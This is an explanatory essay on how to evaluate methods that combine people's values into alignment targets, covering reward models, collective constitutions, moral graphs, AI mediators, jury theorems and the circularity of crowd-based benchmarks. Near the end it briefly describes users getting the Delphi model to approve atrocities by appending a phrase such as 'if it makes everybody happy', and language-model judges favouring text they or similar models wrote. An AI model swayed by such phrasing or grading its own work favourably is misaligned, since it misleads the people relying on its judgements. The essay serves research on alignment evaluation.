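# How to judge methods that combine people's values into a target for AI: what can serve as ground truth

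## What is being graded, and what a reference must do

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict text and are then trained to behave as people want. Often, a developer's own staff and a few dozen hired raters have decided what that means. Some researchers now ask hundreds or thousands of members of the public what an AI system should do, and combine the answers into something a model can learn from. Different ways of combining the answers can produce different results from the same people, so anyone who claims that one is better has to say by what measure.

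*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) uses the term *alignment target* for a data structure that a developer can turn into an objective for training a model, such as a scoring function or a list of written principles. An *aggregation method* is a procedure that takes many people's judgements and returns one alignment target or, in some cases, one collective answer. A *reference* is whatever an evaluator compares that result with to judge whether it is good or bad. Machine-learning researchers usually call this "ground truth", a term that assumes a correct answer exists.

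Researchers turn people's opinions into a chatbot's replies in four steps. They elicit judgements, combine them into a target, train a model on the target, and deploy the model among users. The aggregation method performs the second step, but it also constrains the first, because it can only combine judgements that researchers have elicited. Success at one step does not guarantee success at the next. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a scoring function with desirable aggregation properties need not produce a trained model that shares them. Großmann (2026) extends the concern to deployment in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, where even a system that meets its target can do harm through its interactions with other systems and institutions. A bad reply might therefore come from the sample of people, the aggregation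 method, the training run or the deployment setting, so an evaluator who wants to grade the aggregation method has to keep the other three constant.

### Four ways to combine judgements

The most familiar alignment target is a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. The OpenAI team that built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, set out the recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The team hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. It split every ranking into pairs (nine responses give 36) and fitted the network by minimising the average, over all pairs, of

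−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

Here r is the reward, x the prompt, y_w the response that the rater preferred, y_l the other response, and σ the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards predict an even split between raters, and a gap of 2 predicts that a rater picks the higher-scoring response about 88% of the time. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce responses with high rewards. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Nobody decides how to settle disagreements between raters. Fitting the reward model pools all the comparisons without the raters' names and finds the rewards that fit them best. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls the rater's identity "hidden context" because it affects the answers but the reward model never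 receives it.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how public votes were turned into a constitution, a list of written principles that a language model uses to judge pairs of responses, so that its judgements can stand in for human ones during training. The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults, who voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own. They used Polis, an online platform for large-group deliberation, and 275 statements remained after moderation. Software sorted the voters into two opinion groups by their voting patterns. Each statement then received a group-aware consensus score, which multiplies the estimated chances that a random member of each group agrees with it. Support of 90% and 80% gives 0.72, while support of 100% and 40% gives only 0.40, so a statement that one group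 dislikes scores low even if it is popular overall. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in the constitution that Anthropic, Claude's developer, had written itself. That put the cut-off at 0.723. They merged duplicates by hand and reworded what was left as instructions beginning "Choose the response that…". Several of these steps could have been done differently, and the researchers acknowledge that there was no "true" reference point for the cut-off.

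Klingefjord and colleagues doubt that two people who upvote the same vague sentence share a value, so they propose a moral graph instead. A chatbot asks each participant what they pay attention to when making a hard choice, and condenses the answers into a *values card* with a title, a short summary and a list of those points of attention. The card leaves out merely practical criteria. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend needs it to be open, but the card would include only the wish for a place that allows intimacy. Participants then read machine-written stories in which a person moves from one value to another, and say whether that person became wiser. If a majority says yes, the researchers add an arrow from the first card to the second for a specific context, such as "When advising someone in distress". They find the leading value for a context with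 PageRank, the algorithm Google first used to rank web pages. PageRank gives an arrow more weight if it starts from a card that many other arrows point to, so support accumulates along a chain of cards. A trial with 500 Americans produced 85 values and 100 arrows.

The AI mediator writes a statement that a group can endorse. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, trained one and tested it with 5,734 participants. Members of a small group each write an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many candidate statements, a second model predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule called the Schulze method picks a winner from the predicted rankings. Members write critiques, the system uses them to draft revisions, and the group chooses between the first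 winning statement and the revised one. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe the core of this process as a simulated election and note that a designer could use another voting rule, such as one that amplifies minority voices. The combining rule is also a choice in the other three methods, though it is much harder to see in the reward model.

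### One parent, three replies

In one prompt from the moral graph trial, a parent asks how to make their 10-year-old son behave when he refuses to do his homework and spends all his time at the computer. Suppose a model has three possible responses. Response A sets a firm rule, B explores the boy's reasons, and C is a shorter and slightly worse version of B. Of 100 people, 51 rank them A, B, C and 49 rank them B, C, A. Social choice theorists, who study how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions, call such a full list of rankings a *profile*.

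Head to head, A beats B by 51 votes to 49 and C by the same margin. An option that wins a majority against every rival is a *Condorcet winner*. An option's *Borda score* is the share of people who prefer it to a rival, averaged over all rivals.

| Response | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 51% | 51% | 51% |
| B | 49% | – | 100% | 74.5% |
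| C | 49% | 0% | – | 24.5% |

B wins comfortably by Borda score, but its lead depends entirely on C, which all 100 people rank below B. Without C, A leads B by 51 to 49 on either measure. But 49 people rank A last and nobody ranks B last, which is a fair reason to think B is safer advice for a stranger with a difficult child.

The methods also give different results on this profile. Given unlimited comparisons from these 100 people, a reward model would score B highest, because, as Siththaranjan and colleagues prove, it ranks options by Borda score. A mediator with the same three texts and accurate predictions would return A, because the Schulze method always elects a Condorcet winner if there is one. Halpern and colleagues observe that many developers reduce each pair to its majority verdict before fitting a reward model. The model then ranks responses by how many head-to-head contests they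 win, which puts A first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) makes the general claim that every preference-learning objective implicitly defines a collective decision rule. The public constitution and the moral graph could not use this profile at all, because a ranking does not show whether the 51 would press "agree" on a statement in favour of exploring a child's reasons, or whether they would think that value wiser than their own.

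### The missing answer key

Ordinary machine learning has a routine way to settle such disputes. To test a program that identifies birds in photographs, a researcher sets aside photographs that experts have already labeled by species, runs the program on them and counts the matches. The test works because a bird's species does not depend on the program. The species is a *procedure-independent standard*, a standard of correctness that can be stated without mentioning the procedure being tested.

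Nobody has correct answers to the parent's question that could be held out for testing. Researchers can hold out some of the votes, as developers of reward models routinely do, but this tests only how well a model predicts the next voter. If the held-out votes split 51 to 49 in favor of A over B, a model that always predicts A is right 51% of the time and one that always predicts B is right 49% of the time. Those scores don't show whether the 51 people should prevail over the 49.

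Großmann separates three difficulties. The normative difficulty is deciding whether the target should be what parents ask for, what they would endorse on reflection, or what is good for the child. The epistemic difficulty is finding out what people want and what the advice would lead to. The dynamic difficulty is that the target changes over time, and AI systems may contribute to the change. If millions of parents take a chatbot's advice, for example, their ideas about firmness may change as a result. Better data would ease the epistemic difficulty but do little for the normative one.

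Researchers have dealt with the missing answer key in various ways. Standard reward modelling, as Halpern and colleagues describe it, treats conflicting judgements as noisy observations of a common ground truth, which in the example would make 49 of the 100 people mistaken. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, annotated 94 papers on value alignment and found that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in. Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025) use no labels in *EigenBench*, a benchmark in which language models judge one another's responses against a written constitution, on the ground that reasonable judges may disagree about the correct label. To validate the benchmark, they compared its results with human judgements. They also ran it on GPQA, a test that does have correct answers, where it could recover the ranking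 of models without using the answer key. This is decent evidence that the method can find the better model where "better" has a settled meaning, but it is an assumption that this carries over to values.

### Four demands on a reference

Without an answer key, evaluators use substitutes such as participants' own verdicts, expert opinion, formal axioms or the trained model's behaviour. The substitute must be independent of the method it grades. If an evaluator scores the three responses by Borda count, a reward model will look excellent and the mediator will look poor, but both results follow from the choice of scoring rule. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early paper on training from comparisons, calls it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same pool of people who trained it, since a good result shows only that the model has fitted those people. The InstructGPT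 team also used raters who had produced none of the training data, which helps, though they came from the same vendors. Evaluating with the same software can also compromise independence. GPT-4 conducted the interviews for the moral graph and wrote its stories, so it would be a poor choice to evaluate the result.

A reference must also be relevant to the evaluator's claim. "Most people would pick this response", "people accept how the decision came about" and "this advice helps families" are different claims, and evidence for one may be worthless for another. If survey participants call a moral graph fair, that supports the second claim but is little evidence for the third. The InstructGPT raters had not written the prompts they judged, and the team acknowledges that a rater's reading of a prompt could differ from what its writer intended. The same problem applies to the 100 people in the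 homework example, who may not include the parent and almost certainly don't include the boy. Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, then tested them on mathematics, general knowledge, social bias and helpfulness. They state that none of these tests directly measures whether a model follows its constitution.

A reference must also be reliable, because one that gives a different verdict each time cannot be used to tell a good method from a lucky one. InstructGPT's training raters agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. In the 2019 paper, the researchers agreed about 60% of the time when choosing the best of four texts, where guessing would give 25%. Such disagreement sets a *noise ceiling*, the highest agreement with the reference that any method could reach. If two raters agree on 73% of pairs, the ceiling for matching a single rater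 is about 84% when every pair is equally contentious, and 73% when raters are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest. A method that scores 72% may therefore have almost nothing left to gain. Low agreement can also come from stable differences between people. Two people drawn at random from the 100 agree about A and B only half the time, even if each would give the same answer every time. We can tell carelessness from conviction by asking the same person twice, but not by measuring agreement between different people.

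Coverage is the hardest demand to meet. Halpern and colleagues say that a learned target has to generalise from rated responses to new ones, from collected prompts to new ones, and from the sampled raters to a wider population. A reference limited to the original responses, prompts and raters will miss failures outside them. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. These customers prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Average satisfaction rises slightly, so a reference built from average ratings would count the change as an improvement, even though students who need the information are now less likely to get it.

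Reliability also trades off against coverage. The closest thing this field has to an answer key is a dataset such as ETHICS, which pairs short scenarios with moral verdicts. It labels pushing an elderly man in a wheelchair to the ground as unacceptable. Raters will agree on that nearly every time, so the scenario can't be used to distinguish one aggregation method from another. Klingefjord and colleagues similarly object that such datasets are hard to apply to the morally ambiguous prompts that people actually send. The homework question is one of those prompts, and a reference that omits it leaves out the kind of case on which the methods differ.

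## Is there a right answer for the method to recover?

An evaluator can mark an aggregation method right or wrong only if the question it addresses has a right answer. Political philosophers have long argued about whether voting has a right answer to find, and many start from a distinction John Rawls drew in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). *Procedural justice* (2015), an entry in a reference work on Rawls, gives his examples. When two people share a cake, one can cut and the other choose, and each then gets at least half by her own estimate. Rawls calls this perfect procedural justice, because there is a fair result and a procedure that guarantees it. A criminal trial is imperfect procedural justice, because there is a right result, in which the guilty are convicted and the innocent go free, but no set of court rules always produces it. A lottery is pure procedural justice, because no particular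 winner is the right one, and whoever wins does so justly if every ticket had the same chance.

Even someone who is certain which reply the parent in the homework example should get has no procedure that is guaranteed to find it, so value aggregation is clearly not like cutting a cake. That leaves the trial and the lottery. An evaluator can show that a trial went wrong by finding out who committed the crime, but has to inspect the draw to show that a lottery went wrong, because the winner's identity proves nothing. If aggregation is like a trial, a method that returns the firm rule (response A) may simply be wrong about what is good advice. If it is like a lottery, the evaluator can only examine how the method treated the 100 people.

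### Votes as evidence

The case for the trial starts from the idea that a vote is evidence. The philosopher Joshua Cohen developed this idea in "An Epistemic Conception of Democracy" (1986), replying to the political scientist William Riker, who had argued that election results are too unstable and ambiguous to reveal a popular will. Schwartzberg (2015), in *Epistemic Democracy and its Challenges*, quotes the three elements of Cohen's conception. There must be a standard of correct decisions that is independent of current opinion and of the vote. Voters must be stating beliefs about what that standard requires, not personal preferences. And they must adjust their beliefs partly in light of what others believe. On this view, the 51 people who rank A first are claiming that a firm rule is better advice, and they can be mistaken about that, as a witness can.

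Estlund, in *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation*, gives the best reason I know of for taking this seriously.

Hardly anyone would let a coin flip settle the tax code, even though it treats everyone equally and no method could be fairer. Discussing the options first doesn't explain why a vote would be better, because a coin could still pick among the options that have supporters afterwards. Anyone who thinks a vote is better than that coin flip seems to believe that the vote is more likely to get something right.

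Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 supplies the mathematics. It assumes two options, one of them correct, and an odd number n of voters who each pick the correct one with probability p, independently of one another. The probability that the majority is correct is

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to k = n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k voters are right. With 11 voters, at least six must be right. If p is 0.6, the chances of exactly six, seven, eight, nine, ten and eleven correct votes are 22.1%, 23.6%, 17.7%, 8.9%, 2.7% and 0.4%, so the majority is right about 75% of the time. With 101 voters the figure is about 98%. If p is 0.4, the majority of 11 is right only about 25% of the time and the majority of 101 about 2%. More people help if the typical voter does better than a coin, and make things worse if she does not.

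Real voters are not independent, since they read the same newspapers and make the same mistakes. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that the premises of independence and competence are in tension, and that the conclusion that huge groups are infallible is an artifact of unjustified premises. They accept that larger groups are more reliable, and in an earlier paper (Dietrich and Spiekermann 2012) they prove a jury theorem in which large crowds are fallible but still better than small ones. For example, suppose people are right 70% of the time on four questions out of five, and 20% of the time on the fifth, a trap question. Their average competence is still 60%. But a huge crowd gets the four ordinary questions right and the trap question wrong, so its accuracy levels off at 80% however many people join.

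### Voting rules as estimators

With three or more options, someone who treats votes as evidence has to infer the truth from whole rankings. The statistical approach starts with a noise model, which gives the probability of every possible vote for each possible truth. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the truth under which the actual votes are most probable. Condorcet's noise model assumes that there is a true ranking and that a voter orders any given pair correctly with probability p, which is above one half. If a possible true ranking agrees with *a* of the voters' pairwise judgements and disagrees with *d*, its likelihood is proportional to pᵃ(1 − p)ᵈ.

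In the homework example, 100 people each compare three pairs, which makes 300 judgements. Only three of the six possible rankings agree with more than about a third of those judgements.

| Possible true ranking | Judgements that agree | Judgements that disagree |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 202 | 98 |
| B, A, C | 200 | 100 |
| B, C, A | 198 | 102 |

The most likely ranking is therefore A, B, C, whatever the value of p. But a developer who only needs the single best response has to add up the probabilities of the rankings that put each response first, and two of the plausible rankings put B first. If all six rankings were equally probable before the vote, A is the best response with probability 61% at p = 0.6, but B is the best with probability 53% at p = 0.55. The switch comes at about p = 0.56. So with the same votes and the same theory of error, A is the better choice if people are fairly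 good judges of advice to parents, and B is if they are barely better than chance.

In 1988 Peyton Young proved in general that when p is only just above one half, the option most likely to be best is the one with the highest Borda score. In 2005 Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm asked which familiar rules are maximum-likelihood estimators of the correct winner under at least one noise model in which votes are independent given the correct winner. Borda's rule and other rules that award points by position qualify. A rule fails if two groups of voters can each elect the same option separately but elect a different one when they pool their ballots. The Schulze method, which picks the AI mediator's statement, fails for this reason. This makes it harder to defend as the best guess at a correct answer, though it is no objection to the method as a fair way of settling a disagreement.

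The standard reward model is also an estimator, because minimising its loss is the same as maximising a likelihood. Its noise model is the two-option case of Boltzmann rationality, which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes as a person choosing each option with probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and when β is large she almost always picks the best option. Developers who use this model are in effect running Rawls's trial, whether or not they believe the parent's question has a correct answer.

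### Calibrating on known answers

If a voting rule is meant to find the truth, researchers can test it on questions whose answers they already know. Andrew Mao, Ariel Procaccia and Yiling Chen did this in *Better Human Computation Through Principled Voting* (2013). They asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to rank sliding-tile puzzles by the fewest moves needed to solve them and pictures by the number of dots they contained. The researchers knew the true order and could make the tasks harder or easier, so they could compare the accuracy of several voting rules on the same rankings. They found that people's noisy votes can differ from what popular theoretical models predict, which is a good reason to run such tests rather than rely on derivations like the one above.

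Other researchers have used known answers to design new rules. Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed one in 2017 for questions that most people get wrong, such as whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Each person answers and predicts how others will answer. People who wrongly say yes expect nearly everyone to agree with them. Many of those who say no know that the capital is Harrisburg, but expect most people to say yes. "No" is therefore more common than the group predicted, so the method selects it as the "surprisingly popular" answer. In tests that included state capitals, general knowledge, medical diagnosis and art prices, the method made about 21% fewer errors than a simple majority vote.

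*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent experiment that is closer to the work AI raters do. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Judges chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of an AI model, and chose again. By design, about half the judges began with a false general belief about the topic. Across the human experiments, which involved 507 people, the accuracy of single judges rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. Panels that used weighted voting did best, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. None of the panel methods significantly improved the accuracy of AI judges, even when more judges were added. When panels of similar judges deliberated, those in a correct minority gave up their answer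 more often than those in a mistaken minority corrected theirs. In diverse panels, the opposite happened.

The experiment was mainly about debate and did not compare rules for combining rankings. But it shows that a known answer makes it possible to distinguish a correct minority that gives in from a mistaken minority that corrects itself. Without the answer key, the two look the same because both end in agreement.

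### From puzzles to values

A question such as the parent's is partly factual. Researchers could find out whether a firm rule gets more homework done than a talk about the boy's reasons, and people's votes on that are ordinary evidence. But suppose the rule gets the homework done and the boy resents his parents for it. No one can look up how much the resentment should count, and the assumptions behind the puzzle experiments start to fail here.

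One assumption is that everyone answers the same question. A worker who counts dots has only one thing to report, but a rater who prefers response A may mean that it is best for the child, that it is what she would want to hear, or that it is clearly written. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues complain that alignment techniques conflate people's judgements about a specific norm with their preferences all things considered. Cohen's second element rules out this conflation, but standard preference data do little to enforce it. Better instructions could help, for instance by asking raters what a good adviser would say rather than what they like.

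A worse problem is that votes alone can't show whether people are competent, meaning right more often than chance. Suppose 60% of a large crowd votes for A over B. Either A is correct and people are right 60% of the time, or B is correct and they are right 40% of the time. The votes are equally probable in both cases, so an analyst can't use them to work out which case she is in. She can count the dots when the question is about dots, but with values the whole inference depends on assuming that people are better than chance. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a similar result about inferring what people want from what they do. Without further assumptions, even a preference for simple explanations cannot rule out that a person is systematically choosing the worst options.

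Estlund applies this to the voter who has lost, who can always conclude that the others were probably worse than random on this occasion. Her grounds for thinking so are no weaker than anyone's for thinking them competent. Independence also becomes harder to check. Two workers who miscount different pictures make separate errors, but two people from the same religious or political tradition may share a view because of their upbringing. An analyst who doesn't know the correct view cannot tell whether they share an error or an insight.

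The "surprisingly popular" method shows how a successful test can mislead. Suppose that 51 of the 100 people choose A over B, but on average the group expected 60 to do so. The method would select B, because B was more popular than expected. This makes sense on a question about state capitals, where the gap suggests that some people know something the others don't. On the homework question, the gap may show only that people overestimate how strict their neighbours are. We would need a separate argument to show that supporters of B have better moral information, because a high score on state capitals doesn't establish that.

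Even a method with a proven record of being right might not settle moral questions. Estlund imagines a deck of 1,000 cards, each with a moral statement on which you have no strong opinion, and supposes you accept that exactly 999 of the statements are true. You cut the deck and read that physician-assisted suicide is sometimes permissible. Estlund thinks it is unclear whether the card gives you good reason to believe this, although it would be clear enough if the statement were factual. This problem seems less damaging for AI than for democracy, because a developer needs a model to act in some way and could reasonably follow a reliable deck without asking anyone to believe the statements on it. But nobody has established how often a real method gives true moral answers.

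### If there is nothing to recover

Defenders of the procedural reading can accept all this, because they don't treat the votes as measurements. Their best argument starts from disagreement that more information would not remove. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that aggregated preferences may not track value, welfare or what people find acceptable. They argue that an AI system should instead follow normative standards that suit its social role and that the people it affects negotiate and agree on. Their approach is contractualist, meaning that it justifies a standard by whether the parties could agree to it, so a large benefit to many does not automatically outweigh a serious objection from a few. In the homework case, parents, teachers and people who speak for children might never agree on how strict a family should be. They could still agree that an assistant should ask about the child's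 situation before it recommends a punishment, and the developer could train on that standard without deciding between A and B.

A more mathematical approach to value learning can also do without a ground truth. Suppose two people both want the last cookie. One rates it at 3.5 on her private scale of happiness and the other at 1 on his, and no fact determines how to convert one scale into the other. In *The Pursuit of Happiness*, the philosophers Louis Narens and Brian Skyrms treat the conversion rate as a convention. Each person has an opinion about how the gap between their own best and worst outcomes compares with the other person's gap, and the two opinions can converge on a common rate. Different starting points can lead to different rates, none more correct than the others. An AI system could learn to predict which convention people will settle on, and an evaluator could check that prediction,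 but there would be no true convention to compare it with.

The coin toss remains an awkward objection to the view that only fairness matters, because a coin is fair without counting any votes. One reply is that voting tends to pick what most people think best, while a coin does not. I think that is a sound reason to prefer voting even if there is no truth about what is best, but anyone who gives it accepts that we want more from a method than fairness.

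Defenders who add that deliberation improves the outcome must also accept a standard from outside the procedure. As Estlund points out, a procedure can give better reasons more influence only if something other than the procedure makes them better. The moral graph faces this difficulty when participants judge whether a person became "wiser".

Großmann considers a proposal by Gabriel and Keeling (2025) to align AI with principles that a fair process produces. He finds it more plausible than a search for the one correct value system, but says it moves the problem from finding the right values to defining a fair process. That is still progress for an evaluator, who can at least observe who took part and how much weight each participant got, although people can disagree about whether those features make the process fair.

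### Ideal reflection and local gains

Some views fall between the trial and the lottery. Estlund notes that a procedure-independent standard need only be independent of the *actual* procedure that produced the result, so a hypothetical procedure can supply one. *The epistemic value of the democratic process* (2008) describes Cohen's theory as holding that what is right is roughly what ideal democratic agents would agree on. On this view, real voters can be mistaken even though no moral fact exists apart from what people would accept under the right conditions. In AI alignment, the best-known similar idea is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" (2004), which would have an AI act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer.

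Nobody can consult these ideal people. *Justice After Identity* (Neuman 2026) makes this point about Rawls's original position, a thought experiment in which people choose principles for society without knowing their own class, race, talents or religion. A wealthy person who tries to reason this way still has a lifetime of experience of being wealthy. The details of the idealisation also affect the answer. The economist John Harsanyi derived utilitarianism by imagining a chooser who has an equal chance of being anyone and maximises expected utility. Rawls argued that his choosers would protect basic liberties and give priority to the worst off. An evaluator who appeals to ideal reflection has to say which version she means, and that choice may settle the dispute.

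Neuman suggests that a language model might approximate the missing standpoint, since it has absorbed many people's perspectives and has no social position of its own. But he adds that its output may reflect the selection of its training texts and the restrained language that developers reward. A more modest option is to give real people better conditions for reflection and see how their judgements change. If most of the 51 switched to B after hearing from families who had tried both approaches, that would be some evidence about where ideal reflection leads. It would be weaker evidence if hearing the speakers in a different order moved them back.

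The philosopher Charles Taylor argues that people can show that a move from one outlook to another is a gain without measuring either against a final standard, for example by showing that the new outlook resolves a confusion in the old one. A parent who thought only about obedience may come to see that her son avoids homework because he cannot do it. She now understands why strictness kept failing, and it is hard to imagine her returning to her old view. The arrows in a moral graph are claims of this kind. They can support the judgement that one value improves on another in a given context, but a chain of such improvements does not necessarily lead to the best value.

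### What an evaluator can use

Someone who believes there is a right answer may use any relevant evidence that does not come from the method itself: questions with known answers, expert judgement, or the later effects of the advice. Participants' satisfaction counts as evidence only if satisfied people are more likely to be right. Someone who holds the procedural view should look instead at who was invited, how much influence each person had, which formal properties the rule satisfies, and whether people accept the result for reasons they understand. If the process meets these standards, she cannot fault the method for returning A over B.

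Estlund's own position, epistemic proceduralism, combines the two. On this view, a decision is legitimate, even if it is wrong, when it comes from a fair procedure that, on grounds acceptable to all reasonable citizens, does better than random choice and at least as well as the alternatives. An evaluator then has much less to prove, because she needs evidence of how a method tends to perform over many cases rather than a certified answer to each one. She still needs some cases in which she can tell a better result from a worse one. For ideal reflection, the nearest available evidence is how judgements change with better information and discussion. For Taylor's local gains, it is how people who have held two outlooks compare them. Such people could be asked about the parent's question even if nobody can say what its final answer is.

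## Why agreement with the crowd or with a model is circular

Finding and interviewing people who have held two outlooks takes time and money. An evaluator can instead, at almost no cost, compare a method's result with votes that participants have already cast, or ask a language model which result is better. Either check can be sound if the claim being tested is narrow enough. But a method designed to match votes in a particular way will win any test that measures that kind of match, and a language model tends to favour text that it or a closely related model wrote.

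### Choosing the measure chooses the winner

Suppose five parents say how many minutes a day a 10-year-old should spend at the computer, and they answer 0, 0, 30, 60 and 180. A method has to return one number, *a*, and an evaluator grades the method by how well *a* agrees with the five answers. She needs a loss function, which sets the penalty for returning *a* when a parent answered *y*, and she averages that penalty over the five parents.

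With 0–1 loss, the penalty is 0 for an exact match and 1 for anything else. The average penalty is the share of parents who gave a different answer, so the most common answer, 0 minutes, has the lowest average penalty. With squared error, the penalty is (a − y)². The total has slope 2Σ(a − yᵢ), which is zero only when *a* is the mean, 54 minutes. With absolute error, the penalty is |a − y|. A small increase in *a* raises the penalty for everyone who answered below it and lowers the penalty for everyone who answered above it, so the total stops falling at the median, 30 minutes.

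| Answer returned | Exact matches | Average absolute error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (most common) | 40% | 54 | 7,380 |
| 30 (median) | 20% | 48 | 5,040 |
| 54 (mean) | 0% | 52.8 | 4,464 |

Each answer is best in only one column. An evaluator who chooses squared error has therefore made averaging the winner before reading any parent's answer.

The same thing happens with rankings. A natural penalty is the number of pairs that a ranking puts in the opposite order from a voter's own. The ranking with the smallest total penalty across voters is called the *Kemeny ranking*. It is also the most likely true ranking under Condorcet's noise model, because that likelihood depends only on how many pairwise judgements a ranking matches. Treating votes as evidence of a true ranking can therefore lead to the same rule as just trying to minimize disagreement with voters.

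In the homework example, 51 people rank the responses A, B, C and 49 rank them B, C, A. Four reasonable measures of agreement with these 100 people give the following results.

| What the evaluator measures | Best result | Score | Rival | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choices | A | 51% | B | 49% |
| Average head-to-head share | B | 74.5% | A | 51% |
| Pairwise judgements that a ranking matches | A, B, C | 202 of 300 | B, A, C | 200 of 300 |
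| Log loss of a reward model (lower is better) | B, A, C | 0.575 | any order with A first | above 0.602 |

Developers fit a reward model by minimising log loss. The best-fitting reward model here predicts that 67% of people prefer B to A, although only 49% do, because it gives each response a single score and B's unanimous win over C raises B's score. Developers often then report the model's pairwise accuracy on held-out comparisons. On these votes, the two measures put different responses first.

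This problem doesn't affect every comparison. Every measure in the table ranks C below B because every voter does. Agreement with the crowd can therefore rule out an option that everyone ranks below the same alternative, whichever measure the evaluator uses. But it can't decide between A and B, and the aggregation methods give different answers there.

### What fresh voters add

A careful evaluator will test a method on people whose votes it has never seen, which removes two sources of error. The method may have fitted quirks of the original 100 people, and that sample may be unrepresentative by chance. The standard error of a 51% share among 100 people is about five percentage points, so another 100 people could easily put B ahead on first choices. With 10,000 people, the standard error falls to half a point.

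But suppose the true split in the whole population is exactly 51 to 49. In any large enough new sample, A wins on first choices and B wins on average head-to-head share. Adding voters makes both results more certain but doesn't resolve the conflict between them.

Agreement with votes is a fair test when the claim is only about predicting votes, but it would not show that the parent got good advice. A researcher can use held-out rankings to check the AI mediator's forecasts of how group members will rank its statements. A developer who wants to know whether 200 participants would have given the same result as 2,000 can compare the two results. And if a group agreed beforehand to go by first choices, an evaluator who takes the procedural view can hold the method to that agreement.

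### Ethics by majority label

The first large attempts to score machines on ethics relied on crowd labels. In 2020, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released the ETHICS dataset, which has more than 130,000 examples about justice, duties, virtues, well-being and everyday moral judgement. They took the longer everyday cases from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and kept only posts with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement. At that level of agreement, it hardly matters how the votes are combined, because the most common answer is also the median and the winner of any majority vote. The filter avoids the circularity by discarding the more disputed questions, where it would arise.

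Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in 2021, was a language model trained on 1.7 million crowd judgements to give a verdict, such as "it's rude", on any action described to it. In the team's first tests, human raters accepted up to 92.1% of its verdicts, against 52.3% for GPT-3 without special training. These raters were crowd workers, as were the people who had supplied the training labels. Members of the public soon found that adding a phrase such as "if it makes everybody happy" could get Delphi to approve of atrocities. Its high score with the crowd was little evidence of how well it would judge questions the crowd had never considered.

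In *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022), Travis LaCroix and Alexandra Sasha Luccioni argued that nobody can build a benchmark for whether a system is ethical. A benchmark needs a ground truth, and philosophers disagree about whether moral facts exist and what they are. Crowd labels only record what certain people believe. LaCroix and Luccioni would rather have researchers talk about values than about ethics, because researchers then have to specify whose values they mean.

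Delphi's developers gave a partial answer: their model describes people's moral judgements and does not claim authority over them. Agreement with people is then the right test, for the same reason as with the mediator's forecasts. Zeerak Talat and colleagues objected that a system already takes a moral position when it averages a crowd's judgements and presents the results to users as verdicts. That objection seems right for a public website but much weaker for a research tool.

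A second answer to LaCroix and Luccioni is that a benchmark can be useful without being complete. ETHICS can catch a system whose verdicts hardly anyone would defend, even though it can't distinguish between aggregation methods that all pass it.

In 2025, OpenAI tried something closer to a real test, which it called "collective alignment". It asked about 1,000 people from many countries to rank possible responses to prompts, and compared their rankings with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. The Spec contains principles and no rankings, so OpenAI had a reasoning model use them to rank the same responses. OpenAI reported that participants largely agreed with the Spec, and it revised some passages where they did not.

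This was less circular than Delphi's evaluation, because OpenAI's staff had written the Spec before these people voted, and a poor match could have counted against it. The result still depended on what OpenAI counted as a close match between rankings and on its decision to trust a model's reading of the Spec. If a principle is vague and the model reads it in the way most people would like, the Spec gets credit for the model's interpretation. Once OpenAI had revised the Spec to please these participants, their approval could no longer test the revision. New participants could test it, but their approval would only show that the revision was popular.

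### Judges who favour their own

Language models now do much of the grading that crowd workers used to do, and a model can end up grading its own work or a similar model's. In the plainest case, the same model drafts a result and then scores it, as would happen if GPT-4 graded the moral graph whose stories it wrote. The judge and the drafter may also be different models that share a developer and much of their training data. Models may even replace the people whose values are at issue, so that simulated participants approve what a similar model has written.

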